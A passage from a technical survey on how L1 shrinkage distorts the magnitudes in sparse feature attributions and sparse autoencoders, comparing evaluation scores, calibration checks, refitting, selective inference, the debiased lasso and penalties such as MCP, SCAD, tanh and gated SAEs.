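where β is a constant above 1 that spreads the scores out. It rated the time version as sparser, at 0.80 against 0.40. But subtracting the smallest attribution causes a problem in short lists. With the exponent left out, the true values in the four-effect example score 0.84. Dropping the fourth effect lowers the score to 0.81, so the shorter list counts as less sparse. Long time series usually contain many values near zero, so the problem is smaller there.

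### How common scores respond to shrinkage

The table compares three explanations of the four-effect example. The first uses the L1 values at λ = 0.5, the second halves every true effect, and the third gives the first two effects exactly and omits the other two.

| Score | 4.5, 1.5, 0.3, 0 | 2.5, 1, 0.4, 0.15 | 5, 2, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with true effects | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Pearson correlation with true effects | 0.999 | 1 | 0.992 |
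| Linear datamodelling score | 0.994 | 1 | 0.970 |
| Fall in output after deleting the top two | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of values (output: 8.1) | 6.3 | 4.05 | 7 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 1.02 | 5.96 | 0.49 |
| Infidelity after rescaling | 0.18 | 0 | 0.29 |

The three correlation scores are highest for the halved values and lowest for the exact two-feature list. Multiplying all the estimates by a positive constant, or subtracting the same amount from each, does not change the Pearson correlation. It therefore cannot detect the constant shift from an L1 penalty, except where an estimate has reached zero.

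The linear datamodelling score, one of the main measures in the ContextCite tests, is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across random deletions of features. Each predicted output is the sum of the remaining features' attributions. Shrinkage lowers the score only when it changes the order of these sums. Suppose three features have effects of 5, 3 and 3. Deleting the last two lowers the output by 6, while deleting the first lowers it by 5. If each attribution is 1.5 too low, the predicted drops are 3 and 3.5, so the order is reversed. A constant shift in the attributions matters more for this score when many small effects add up.

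A deletion test uses the attributions only to decide which inputs to delete. Rezaei and Liu set every input with an attribution above a small threshold to zero and count how often the predicted class changes. They found that LIME's sparse explanations often omitted inputs that mattered. On spoken digits, deleting the inputs LIME selected never changed the prediction of one of their two networks, while deleting those selected by a method that covers up parts of the input changed it 94% of the time. If the threshold applies to raw values, shrinkage can affect the test slightly. At a threshold of 0.4, for example, an input whose effect of 0.8 has shrunk to 0.3 would not be deleted.

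The result also depends on what counts as deletion. In a standardised heartbeat recording, zero represents the average signal rather than no signal. With these recordings, deletions based on explanations from DeepLIFT, an attribution method, changed 4% of one network's predictions. When Rezaei and Liu shifted each recording so that its lowest value was zero and recomputed the attributions, the figure was 100%.

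The sum-to-output check tests whether the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. It detects shrinkage when the effects have the same sign, but effects of 5 and −5 still add up to zero after shrinking to 4.5 and −4.5. The check also misses values that are too large because they include omitted effects, as the KernelSHAP example showed.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures errors in size directly. In a simple version, one deletes a random set S of features and compares the sum of their attributions aᵢ with the actual fall in the model's output:

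$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_i-\big(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

In the table, each feature has an assumed 50% chance of being deleted. By this score, the exact two-feature list is the best of the three and the halved list is by far the worst.

An evaluator can first multiply all the attributions by the factor that minimises infidelity, which is an option in the Captum library. Rescaling is reasonable for methods whose values have no natural unit, but it removes much of the error that shrinkage causes. For the L1 values, the best factor is 1.23, which changes them to 5.55, 1.85, 0.37 and 0. Infidelity falls from 1.02 to 0.18, although the third effect is still less than half its true size. The L1 list now scores better than the exact two-feature list, and the halved list has no error. An infidelity result is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of magnitudes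 unless the evaluator reports whether the attributions were rescaled.

Some scores for SAEs include a similar correction. To check whether an SAE has found a known concept, such as the sentiment of a text, Gao and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the concept from a single latent. The regression's slope and constant can offset a proportional loss and a constant shift in the latent's values, so the score measures how well the latent separates the two classes, regardless of the size of its activation.

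### Calibration

Attributions are calibrated if features with a reported value of v have a true effect of v on average. To test this, one can regress the true effects on the reported values and check for a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Both checks are necessary. For the L1 values in the four-effect example, the slope is close to 1, at 1.02, but the intercept is 0.41 because the values are shifted. For the halved values, the intercept is 0 but the slope is 2.

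Omitted features also affect the regression. If the regression includes all four features, the exact two-feature list has an intercept of 0.48, because two real effects are reported as zero. If the regression includes only the listed features, the intercept is 0 for the exact list and exactly 0.5 for the L1 values, which is the size of the shift.

Quantitative accuracy is hard to measure because the true effects are usually unknown. Researchers can set the effects themselves in artificial data. Lyu and colleagues did this for SGShift but did not compare the estimated sizes with the true ones. Otherwise, researchers can delete one feature at a time and measure the change in output, but when features can substitute for one another, this measures something different from a surrogate's coefficient.

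### Relative reconstruction bias

For an SAE, the true strengths of the concepts are unknown, but the original activation vector x is available. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ask whether the reconstruction x̂ would fit better if one multiplied it by a constant. The factor that minimises the average squared error is E[x̂·x]/E‖x̂‖², and the relative reconstruction bias is its inverse:

$$\gamma=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat x\cdot x]}$$

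If γ is 1, rescaling the reconstructions would not reduce the error. If γ is 0.8, they are too small, and multiplying them by 1.25 would minimize the error.

Suppose an activation vector contains two concepts with perpendicular directions and strengths of 4 and 2. One SAE reconstructs the first concept exactly and misses the second, while another reconstructs both but shrinks each by 10.6%. Both reconstructions are 0.894 times as long as the original, so a ratio of lengths, like the one Wright and Sharkey used, does not distinguish the two errors. Dividing ‖x̂‖² by x̂·x does, giving a γ of 16/16 = 1 for the first SAE and 16/17.9 = 0.894 for the second.

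The first SAE's reconstruction, x̂, is an exact projection of x onto the directions it uses, so it contains everything in x that lies along them. The remaining error is perpendicular to x̂, so x̂·x equals ‖x̂‖² and γ is 1, even though x̂ is shorter than x.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, on a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as λ rose. It was about 1 for their own design, which applies the penalty only to detecting features. Results on Pythia-2.8B were similar. Researchers can calculate γ from the average squared lengths and the reconstruction error, so they can track it throughout training with little extra computation.

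Individual magnitudes can be wrong even when γ is 1. If two perpendicular concepts both have a strength of 2 and the SAE gives 2.4 and 1.2, the errors cancel and γ is 1. A least-squares fit also has a γ of 1, even if its coefficients include part of the effect of omitted features. γ is also 1 under regression dilution, because the estimates already minimise the squared error. Strong latents also dominate the average. For the L1 values in the four-effect example, γ is 0.88, a shrinkage of 12%, which is close to the 10% loss of the largest effect and far from the 62.5% loss of the third.

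The constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction can also bring γ closer to 1. Suppose an SAE reproduces this constant exactly but shrinks everything else by 20%. If the constant accounts for half of the average squared length of x, γ is 0.91 instead of 0.8.

### The refinement test

To test whether the encoder's activations are too low, Gao and colleagues first record which latents are active on each input. They then keep this set of latents and the decoder fixed, and search for the nonnegative activations that minimise the squared error. If the encoder's values are too low, the new ones should be higher on average.

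At λ = 0.5 in the four-effect example, the test raises 4.5 to 5, 1.5 to 2 and 0.3 to 0.8, and leaves the fourth effect at zero. The misfit falls from 0.84 to 0.09. The sum of the values rises by 24%, but the individual values rise by 11%, 33% and 167%, so an average increase understates the error in weak latents.

Gao and colleagues found that refitting tended to raise the activations of SAEs with an L1 penalty. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and not consistently up or down. Refitting clearly improved both types' reconstructions and the language model's predictions from them, but it closed only part of the gap between the L1 and TopK SAEs. Like the earlier result from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, this suggests that the L1 SAEs also had worse directions or supports.

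Bal repeated the test in the toy model with 5,000 new activation vectors.

| SAE | Active latents | Fall in squared error | Average change in active magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

The evidence for shrinkage is in the last column. A fall in error after refitting does not show that the original values were too low, because the error also falls by almost two thirds for TopK. Its encoder computes all activations in one step, which makes some too high and others too low, and refitting corrects both.

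The percentages probably do not carry over to language models. Applying them to the average errors in the earlier table gives errors after refitting of about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, so refitting would more than close the gap. The estimate is rough because those errors are averages over three runs and the L1 SAE had slightly more active latents. But it differs from what Gao and colleagues found, and it suggests that wrong magnitudes explain more of the L1 SAE's error in the toy model than in a language model.

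Because the support is fixed, the test also misses concepts whose latent should be active but isn't. In a later run of the TopK SAE with k = 4, Bal found two such cases among the 22 recovered features. The toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, and in both cases the SAE had only one latent for the pair. Since activations cannot be negative, the latent was active for one feature but stayed at zero on all 500 inputs that contained the other, and refitting would leave it at zero.

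### Choosing the penalty strength

λ determines both the length of the list and the amount of shrinkage, so the choice of λ affects every score above. Cross-validation picks the value that gives the best predictions on held-out data. A fixed budget sets the number of features, and error control limits the number of irrelevant ones. Some researchers instead look for a bend in the curve, beyond which extra features improve the fit much less.

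These rules can give very different magnitudes, as in the earlier case of 20 uncorrelated features, where one has an effect of 5, the other 19 have none, and each estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | λ | Reported effect (true: 5) | Irrelevant features listed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected prediction error | 1.4 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Budget of one feature, typical dataset | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
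| At most a 5% chance of any irrelevant feature | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Cross-validation is meant to find the λ in the first row, which predicts best. A larger λ would remove more irrelevant features but also shrink the estimate of the real effect, and beyond 1.4 the shrinkage hurts prediction more than the removal helps. The best λ for prediction therefore leaves about three irrelevant features in the list. A λ chosen for error control almost always removes them, but it shrinks the estimate of the real effect to 40% of its true size.

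Ramaswamy and colleagues choose λ at the bend in their curve, where the slope changes sharply. This method is easy to explain, but it depends on the scale of the axes. With exact values in the four-effect example, adding the first three features lowers the misfit from 29.73 to 4.73, then 0.73, then 0.09. On an ordinary axis, the curve bends sharply after the first feature. On a logarithmic axis, it is nearly straight, because each feature removes between 84% and 88% of the remaining misfit. On an L1 curve, the position of the bend also depends on shrinkage, because lowering λ both adds features and enlarges the existing values.

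TopK lets researchers set the number of active latents, k, directly, which makes it simple to compare methods at the same k. But Gao and colleagues say that using exactly k latents for every token is probably not ideal, and the best k differed between their tests. Raising k made known concepts easier to find and made the effects of single latents on the output sparser, but it also made the latents harder to describe with simple token patterns. These trends did not hold when k approached the number of entries in the activation vector.

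### Tests with users

Whether people need accurate numbers depends on what they use them for, and few proposed scores have any support from user tests. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that only about 20% of work on such scores included real users. The paper's experiment compares four kinds of feature weights. "Faithful" weights reproduce the model's output near the input as closely as possible. "Sparse" weights do so with few nonzero values, and "robust" weights change little between similar inputs. The fourth kind is both sparse and robust.

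Nofshin and colleagues first simulated the study with small decision trees in place of people. They then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving a median of ten per condition. The participants gave medical care to fictional aliens, so that they could not rely on prior knowledge. Each saw ten examples with the correct answers and then answered 30 questions.

| Task | Best in the simulation | Result for all participants |
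|---|---|---|
| Say whether a decision used a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Say whether a score rises or falls after a change | Robust | Robust beat sparse |
| Predict the model's decision | Faithful and sparse, equally | Faithful beat sparse and robust combined |
| Predict the decision under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

The result is clearest for forbidden features. The model's weight on the forbidden feature was often small, about 0.05, and a sparse explanation could leave it out. Participants tended to check whether the weight was exactly zero, so they needed a complete list of the features with nonzero weights more than they needed accurate magnitudes. An L1 penalty would be especially harmful here because it removes small effects first.

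The evidence that brevity helps under time pressure is weaker. Nofshin and colleagues write that sparse explanations beat faithful ones (p < 0.01), but their table shows no significant difference across all participants. They also analysed the better-performing half of each group separately and found that 13 of the 17 differences the simulation predicted were significant, compared with seven among all participants. Selecting people by their results weakens this evidence, especially in groups of about ten.

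The sparse explanations in this experiment also had no L1 shrinkage. Nofshin and colleagues searched for the most faithful weights that met the sparsity requirement. For one input, the first feature's weight was −4.00 in the sparse explanation and −1.00 in the faithful one. For the prediction tasks, they chose a model that a sparse explanation could describe with full accuracy, so participants could have a shorter list without losing accuracy.

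None of the tasks required an estimate of size. The answers were yes or no, up or down, and healthy or sick. Halving every weight would not change which answer the weights supported. To measure the harm from shrinkage, an experiment would need questions about amounts, such as how far an alien's risk score would fall after a given treatment, and would need to compare shrunken weights with refitted ones for the same features.

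## Estimating sizes again after selection

LIME's K-Lasso and KernelSHAP avoid L1 shrinkage by refitting a model on the features they select. But refitting can make magnitudes too large. The model may attribute part of the dropped features' effect to the kept ones, as in the KernelSHAP example. Magnitudes can also be too large because a feature is more likely to be selected when noise has inflated its estimate. Corrections exist for both errors, but they require more data, wider intervals or a longer list of features.

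### Least squares after the Lasso

The simplest version fits ordinary least squares using only the features the Lasso selected. In the four-effect example at λ = 0.8, this restores the first two magnitudes from 4.2 and 1.2 to 5 and 2. When features are uncorrelated, the analyst can raise λ to shorten the list without lowering the remaining magnitudes.

Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, proved that, as the data grow, the prediction error after refitting falls at least as fast as the Lasso's, and that refitting has a smaller bias. This holds even if the Lasso misses some relevant features, because the ones it misses have small coefficients. If the Lasso includes every relevant feature and few others, the error after refitting falls faster than the Lasso's.

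Refitting also enlarges the estimates for irrelevant features, which should be zero. In the earlier case of 20 features, only one of which has an effect, the λ that predicts best keeps about three irrelevant features. Their estimates average about 0.45 in size under the penalty and 1.85 after refitting. The same refit corrects the estimate of the real effect from 3.6 to 5.

Belloni and Chernozhukov therefore also tested versions that drop the smallest Lasso coefficients before refitting. One version drops as many features as possible while the refitted model still fits the data better than the Lasso by a set margin. They simulated 100 observations of 500 correlated features, five of which affected the outcome. All the methods performed similarly when the effects were very weak. Refitting clearly beat the Lasso when the effects were of intermediate strength, and dropping small coefficients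 first improved the results further when the effects were strong.

### The relaxed lasso

Meinshausen (2007) proposed a compromise called the relaxed lasso, which uses one penalty strength to select features and a weaker one to estimate their magnitudes. Selecting with λ = 0.8 and estimating with λ = 0.1 gives 4.9 and 1.9 in the four-effect example. *Extended Comparisons* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, which the first section cited on exact selection, uses a simpler version that averages the Lasso and least-squares estimates:

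$$\hat\beta^{\text{relax}}=\gamma\,\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}+(1-\gamma)\,\hat\beta^{\text{LS}}$$

Both estimates use the features that the Lasso selected. At γ = 1 the result is the Lasso estimate, at γ = 0 it is the fully refitted estimate, and at γ = 0.5 the two magnitudes are 4.6 and 1.6. The glmnet package offers this kind of fit as an option, according to its documentation page *The Relaxed Lasso*.

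*Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* compares the relaxed lasso with the three methods in its title at ten signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. This ratio is the variance that the features explain divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 1, even a perfect model would explain only half of the variance in the outcome. The paper tunes each method to minimize prediction error on a separate validation set.

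The Lasso predicted better than best-subset selection at low ratios but worse at high ones. In one set of simulations with correlated features and equal effects, the two methods predicted equally well at a ratio of about 1.22 with 100 observations of 10 features, and at about 0.42 with 500 observations of 100 features. With 1,000 features and at most 100 observations, best-subset selection often did not overtake the Lasso at any ratio, though its solver had only three minutes for each list length and might have done better with more time.

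The relaxed lasso matched or beat the other methods in nearly all settings. It also gave shorter lists than the Lasso except at low ratios, because the λ that gives the Lasso its best predictions keeps extra features. With 500 observations of 100 features, computing all the relaxed lasso's candidate solutions took about 0.009 seconds, compared with roughly two hours for best-subset selection.

These results concern predictions, and a γ that predicts well may not give accurate magnitudes. With noisy data, validation selects a γ near 1, which keeps most of the shrinkage. An analyst who wants unshrunken magnitudes has to set γ to 0 and accept the extra variance.

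A surrogate model's R² gives a rough idea of the signal-to-noise ratio, because the part of the complex model's output that the surrogate cannot reproduce acts much like noise. An R² of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 4, where refitting usually helps, while an R² of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of only 0.25.

Refitting cannot correct a poor choice of features. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) points out that the relaxed lasso uses the features the Lasso selects, so it inherits the Lasso's weaknesses in selection. Still, *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) uses the relaxed lasso as its main bias-corrected benchmark, citing tests in which it matched or outperformed MCP, a penalty designed to shrink large effects less.

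### Effects of omitted features

Suppose two features have true effects of 2 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the Lasso drops the second feature and estimates the first feature's effect as 1.66. Refitting on the first feature alone gives 2.16, because the estimate includes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from the dropped feature. The Lasso estimate includes the same 0.16, but the penalty lowers the estimate by 0.5.

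The refitted value is closer to 2 here, and without noise this is always true when the Lasso drops one of two features. When it drops several features, the Lasso value can be closer instead. Suppose the main feature has an effect of 2, and four others, uncorrelated with each other, each have an effect of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.4 with the main one. At λ = 0.5, the Lasso drops all four and gives 2.3 for the main feature, while refitting gives 2.8. Omitting the four features raises the estimate by 0.8, and the Lasso's shrinkage offsets 0.5 of that error, but refitting removes the shrinkage.

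In the two-feature example, 2.16 is the best coefficient for predicting the output from the first feature alone. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) takes this view of coefficients, treating the selected model as an approximation whose coefficients have their own correct values. But an explanation that tells someone what to change needs the effect of raising the first feature by 1 while the second stays fixed, which is 2.

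### Selection on noise

A refitted estimate can be too high even when all the features are uncorrelated. Suppose a feature has a true effect of 0.6, its unpenalised estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the method lists the feature only when the estimate exceeds 1. This happens in about 21% of datasets, when noise raises the estimate by more than 0.4. In those datasets, the refitted value averages 1.28, more than twice the true effect. Soft thresholding with λ = 1 subtracts 1 from the same estimates, so they average 0.28.

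In this example, shrinkage overcorrects but is still closer to the true effect than refitting. Refitting becomes more accurate on average once the true effect exceeds about 0.85. An effect of 5 passes the cut-off in almost every dataset, so its refitted value averages 5 and its penalised value averages 4. The choice between the two therefore matters most for entries near the bottom of the list.

Explanations contain this kind of noise whenever they depend on random samples, as with LIME's variants and ContextCite's deletions. The SAE experiments that rescaled latents after training, the refinement test, and Latent Scaling also hold part of an earlier fit fixed while estimating magnitudes. Their error comes mainly from what the SAE or crosscoder has learned to represent, so more samples alone would not remove it.

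### Sample splitting

The most direct remedy is to select features on one part of the data and estimate their effects on another. Noise in the second part did not influence the selection, so it is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. In the example, the second estimate averages 0.6.

Splitting the data removes the systematic overestimate, but each part contains less data. If the analyst splits the dataset in half, the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The typical error (root mean square) is then also 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 from refitting on the full dataset. Soft thresholding has a typical error of only 0.40.

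New samples are often easier to get when explaining a model than when analysing patients, because the model can be run again. A LIME user could choose features with one set of 5,000 variants and fit their weights on another 5,000, which doubles the number of model runs but leaves the noise in each fit unchanged. ContextCite could use its first 32 deletions to choose five sentences and 32 new deletions to estimate their effects. Because it deletes sentences independently, the sentences it didn't choose would add noise to the new estimates but no systematic error.

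Selection itself may need relatively few runs. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats each run on a masked input as a message that carries a limited amount of information. To identify which k of d features matter, the number of runs T must satisfy

$$T>\frac{k}{C_{\max}}\log_2\frac{d}{k}$$

where C_max is an upper limit on the bits that one run can provide. Finding five features among 100 takes about 22 bits by this formula, and the paper argues that estimating a value for every feature takes far more runs. The bound is only a minimum and covers only the support, so estimating the magnitudes of the selected features needs a budget of its own.

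### Selective inference

When new samples are expensive, selective inference uses the same data to select features and estimate their effects, and corrects for the selection. Lee and colleagues show how to do this for the Lasso. If λ is fixed in advance, the Lasso selects a given list of features with given signs exactly when the outcomes satisfy a set of linear inequalities. With everything else in the data held fixed, these inequalities restrict a coefficient's least-squares estimate to a known range. The estimate therefore follows a normal distribution cut off at the ends of this range. The confidence interval contains every true effect under which the observed estimate would not be unusually high or low.

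In the example with a cut-off of 1 and noise of 0.5, the correction gives these 95% intervals.

| Refitted estimate | Ordinary interval | Interval corrected for selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.1 | −8.1 to 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 |

An estimate well above the cut-off would have made the list anyway, so the correction barely changes its interval. An estimate just above the cut-off is compatible with a wide range of true effects, including large negative ones whose estimates passed the cut-off by chance. Its corrected interval accurately reflects this uncertainty, but is too wide for a reader to learn much about the size of the effect.

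The same correction is simpler with p-values. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) rescales a p-value according to the range that selection allows. If a test is run only when the p-value is below some limit, the corrected p-value is the original divided by that limit. The cut-off of 1 here corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.023. An estimate of 1.1 has an ordinary p-value of 0.014, which becomes 0.61 after correction. For an estimate of 1.5, the p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.06.

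Lee and colleagues applied their method to a diabetes dataset in which the Lasso selected body-mass index, blood pressure and two blood measurements. For strong effects, the corrected intervals were almost the same as the ordinary ones, while intervals from splitting the data in half were about 1.4 times as wide. One of the blood measurements was statistically significant by the ordinary interval but not after any of the corrections they tried. The method assumes normally distributed noise whose variance is known or easy to estimate. It also requires a lot of computation when the Lasso selects many variables, unless the analyst fixes the signs of the coefficients as well as the list of selected variables. Fixing the signs widens the intervals for weak effects.

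### The debiased lasso

Selective inference corrects the estimates for the features on the list. The debiased lasso instead estimates an effect for every candidate feature, as if no selection had taken place. Javanmard and Montanari (2013), in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression*, develop a version of it that builds on work by Zhang and Zhang and by van de Geer and colleagues. For n observations with features X and outcomes y, the estimate is

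$$\hat\beta^{u}=\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}+\frac1n\,M X^{\top}\!\left(y-X\hat\beta^{\text{lasso}}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the remainder that the Lasso did not fit. Multiplying it by Xᵀ/n measures how strongly each feature still correlates with this remainder. M, an approximate inverse of the features' covariance matrix, then divides the remainder correctly among correlated features.

In the example with effects of 2 and 0.2, the Lasso gives 1.66 and 0. The remainder still has a covariance of 0.5 with the first feature and 0.472 with the second. Using the exact inverse of the correlation matrix as M gives corrections of 0.34 and 0.2, which bring the estimates to 2 and 0.2. The formula removes the shrinkage, and also the error that refitting would have left by omitting the second feature.

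When features are uncorrelated and standardised, M is the identity matrix, so the correction adds each feature's remaining covariance with the residual to its estimate. For a listed feature, this covariance is exactly λ in the direction of the estimate's sign, so adding it undoes soft thresholding. An unlisted feature has an estimate of zero, and its remaining covariance is its whole unpenalised estimate. In the four-effect example at λ = 0.5, the estimates go from 4.5, 1.5, 0.3 and 0 back to 5, 2, 0.8 and 0.3. These are identical to the estimates from a fit without any penalty and are no longer sparse. With noisy data, every irrelevant feature would also get a nonzero value.

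The method is useful mainly when there are more features than observations, because ordinary least squares then has no unique solution. The sample covariance matrix also has no exact inverse in that case. Javanmard and Montanari choose each row of M to keep the variance of the corresponding estimate small while keeping the product of M and the covariance matrix close to the identity. Van de Geer and colleagues build M from a separate Lasso regression of each feature on the others, which requires that each feature depend directly on only a few others, an assumption Javanmard and Montanari do not need. Both approaches solve one optimisation problem per feature, and *Fast Debiasing of the LASSO Estimator* (2025) aims to reduce this computation.

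A 95% confidence interval for one effect is

$$\hat\beta^{u}_i\pm1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{(M\hat\Sigma M^\top)_{ii}}{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the features in the sample. With uncorrelated features, 400 observations and σ = 1, the interval is about 0.1 on either side. The fourth effect in the example would then be 0.3 ± 0.1, so an analyst could tell that it is real although the Lasso reports zero.

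These intervals assume a linear model, features without extreme values or near-duplicates, and a true support (the number of features with nonzero effects) much smaller than √n/log p, where n is the number of observations and p is the number of candidate features. *Debiasing the Lasso under Weaker Tail Assumptions* (2026) relaxes the condition on extreme values. The limit on the support is harder to avoid. With 10,000 observations and 1,000 features, √n/log p is about 14. For ContextCite's example of 98 sentences and 32 deletions, it is 1.2, so the theory gives no assurance even if only two or three sentences matter. With 256 deletions, it is still 3.5. The formula is a rough guide because it ignores constants, but it suggests that debiasing would need many more model runs than ContextCite normally uses.

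### A short list and accurate magnitudes

The two methods can be combined by taking the list from the Lasso and the magnitudes from the debiased lasso, but using the same data for both brings back selection on noise. With uncorrelated features, the debiased estimate equals the unpenalised one, so the estimate for the feature with a true effect of 0.6 would again average 1.28 whenever the Lasso selected that feature. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014) notes that debiasing targets a fixed set of coefficients, and that it is much less clear how to adapt the method to coefficients selected using the data.

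The list of features and their magnitudes may therefore have to come from different estimates, preferably on different samples. Selection on one sample determines which features to show. A fit on the other sample can include many more features, so that the listed ones do not absorb the effects of the rest, but the explanation shows only the magnitudes of the listed features. Knockoffs, which SGShift-K uses to limit false selections, can help select the features but do not provide their magnitudes.

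Separate estimates can confuse a reader who also sees the Lasso's coefficients. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *Alternative Likelihood Approximations for High-Dimensional Intervals for Lasso*, object that intervals based on debiasing often agree poorly with the Lasso estimates. They construct intervals that always contain the Lasso estimate and require only that the intervals contain the true values at the target rate on average across all features. In simulations with 101 features and a target of 80%, one of their methods averaged very close to 80% at every sample size.

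Within this average, coverage was above the target for effects near zero and fell as effects grew, because the penalty shifts large estimates but leaves small ones near their true values. A sparse explanation shows mostly large effects, so its readers would see the least reliable intervals.

### Uses in explaining machine-learning models

Recent work has applied selective inference to machine-learning models mainly to test whether a selected feature or region is more than noise. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 test for graph neural networks' saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that influenced the output. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for selective inference in deep learning models, and *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026) automates such tests for a broad class of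 feature-selection algorithms. A valid p-value can justify including a feature in an explanation, but it does not show that the reported magnitude is right.

Work on SHAP is closer to the question of size. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) brings statistical inference to SHAP values, while *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares several corrections for attributions that are too large. Decision trees choose their splits on noisy training data, so SHAP values from the same data can credit features that only helped to fit the noise. Because this error is overestimation, one of the corrections splits the sample and shrinks the original SHAP values according to how well they agree with values from data the model has not seen.

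*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* includes experiments on simulated data in which only one feature is informative, the features have different numbers of categories, and the signal strength ranges from 0 to 0.3. A further test checks whether each method ranks informative features above uninformative ones. Like the benchmarks for ContextCite and SGShift, this test does not measure the size of the attributions. A direct test of refitting or debiasing would apply the method to a model with known effects and compare each reported magnitude with the true one, separately for strong features and for those that were barely selected.

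## Penalties and encoders that shrink less

Refitting removes shrinkage after a method has chosen its features. Some penalties avoid most of the shrinkage from the start because they stop growing once a value is large. Under Fan and Li's condition, the shrinkage in an estimate equals the slope of the penalty at the estimated size, which is zero where the penalty has stopped growing.

Fan and Li's own penalty, SCAD, has the same slope as the L1 penalty for estimates up to λ. The slope then falls steadily and reaches zero at 3.7λ, the value they recommend. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) begins to level off immediately. Its slope is

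$$p'(|\beta|)=\max\left(\lambda-\frac{|\beta|}{a},\,0\right)$$

With λ = 0.5 and a = 3, the penalty's slope is zero for estimates of 1.5 or more, so effects of 5 and 2 keep their full size. The effect of 0.8 shrinks to 0.45, the solution of 0.8 = β + 0.5 − β/3.

The adaptive lasso, which Hui Zou introduced in 2006, keeps the L1 penalty but weights it separately for each feature, for example by 1 divided by the size of a first, unpenalised estimate. Features with large first estimates therefore get small penalties. The table compares these methods on the four-effect example at λ = 0.5. Best-subset selection applies hard thresholding when features are uncorrelated. The tanh penalty comes from work on sparse autoencoders.

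| Method | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Adaptive lasso, weights 1/z | 4.9 | 1.75 | 0.175 | 0 |
| SCAD | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| MCP, a = 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Tanh penalty | 5.00 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Hard thresholding | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |

All of these methods improve on the Lasso for the two large effects, but only hard thresholding estimates the third correctly. The adaptive lasso estimates the third less accurately than the Lasso does, because a weight of 1/0.8 raises the penalty on that feature. This is partly because its cut-off at λ = 0.5 is about 0.71 instead of 0.5. With λ = 0.25, the cut-off returns to 0.5 and the estimates are 4.95, 1.88, 0.49 and 0.

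### The price of a penalty that levels off

A penalty that levels off is not convex, so a fit can reach different answers depending on where it starts. Suppose two features have true effects of 0.5 each and a correlation of 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the Lasso has a single solution, 0.22 for each feature. MCP with a = 3 has two equally good solutions, 0.6 for the first feature and 0 for the second, or the reverse. With two features, this MCP objective is guaranteed to be convex only if their correlation is below 2/3. The adaptive lasso avoids the problem because its objective is convex once the weights are fixed, but it needs a usable first estimate.

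Estimates near the cut-off also become less stable. With hard thresholding, the estimate jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the cut-off. MCP has no jump in the one-feature case, but its estimate rises 1.5 times as fast as z between 0.5 and 1.5, which amplifies noise in z by 50%. MCP approaches hard thresholding as *a* approaches 1, and the Lasso as *a* grows. With uncorrelated features, hard thresholding gives the same values as selection followed by refitting, so it also overestimates effects that only just pass the cut-off.

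### The tanh penalty

In an SAE, the simplest change is to replace the sum of the activations fᵢ in the training loss with a sum that levels off:

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\tanh(f_i)$$

An activation of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to this sum, an activation of 1 adds 0.76, and activations of 3 and 30 both add almost 1. The penalty therefore works like a count for strong activations and like L1 for weak ones, which is why the effect of 0.8 in the table still loses more than half its size. Implementations first multiply the activations by a constant, because their scale determines which ones the penalty treats as weak.

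The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use this penalty. The penalty appeared in early 2024 in a short Anthropic note, *Tanh Penalty in Dictionary Learning*. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite that note as an example of why L0 and reconstruction quality do not fully describe an SAE.

### Gated SAEs

The gated SAE, also from 2024, keeps the L1 penalty but stops it from acting on the magnitudes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the encoder into two paths. For latent i, with encoder direction wᵢ and decoder constant b, the paths compute

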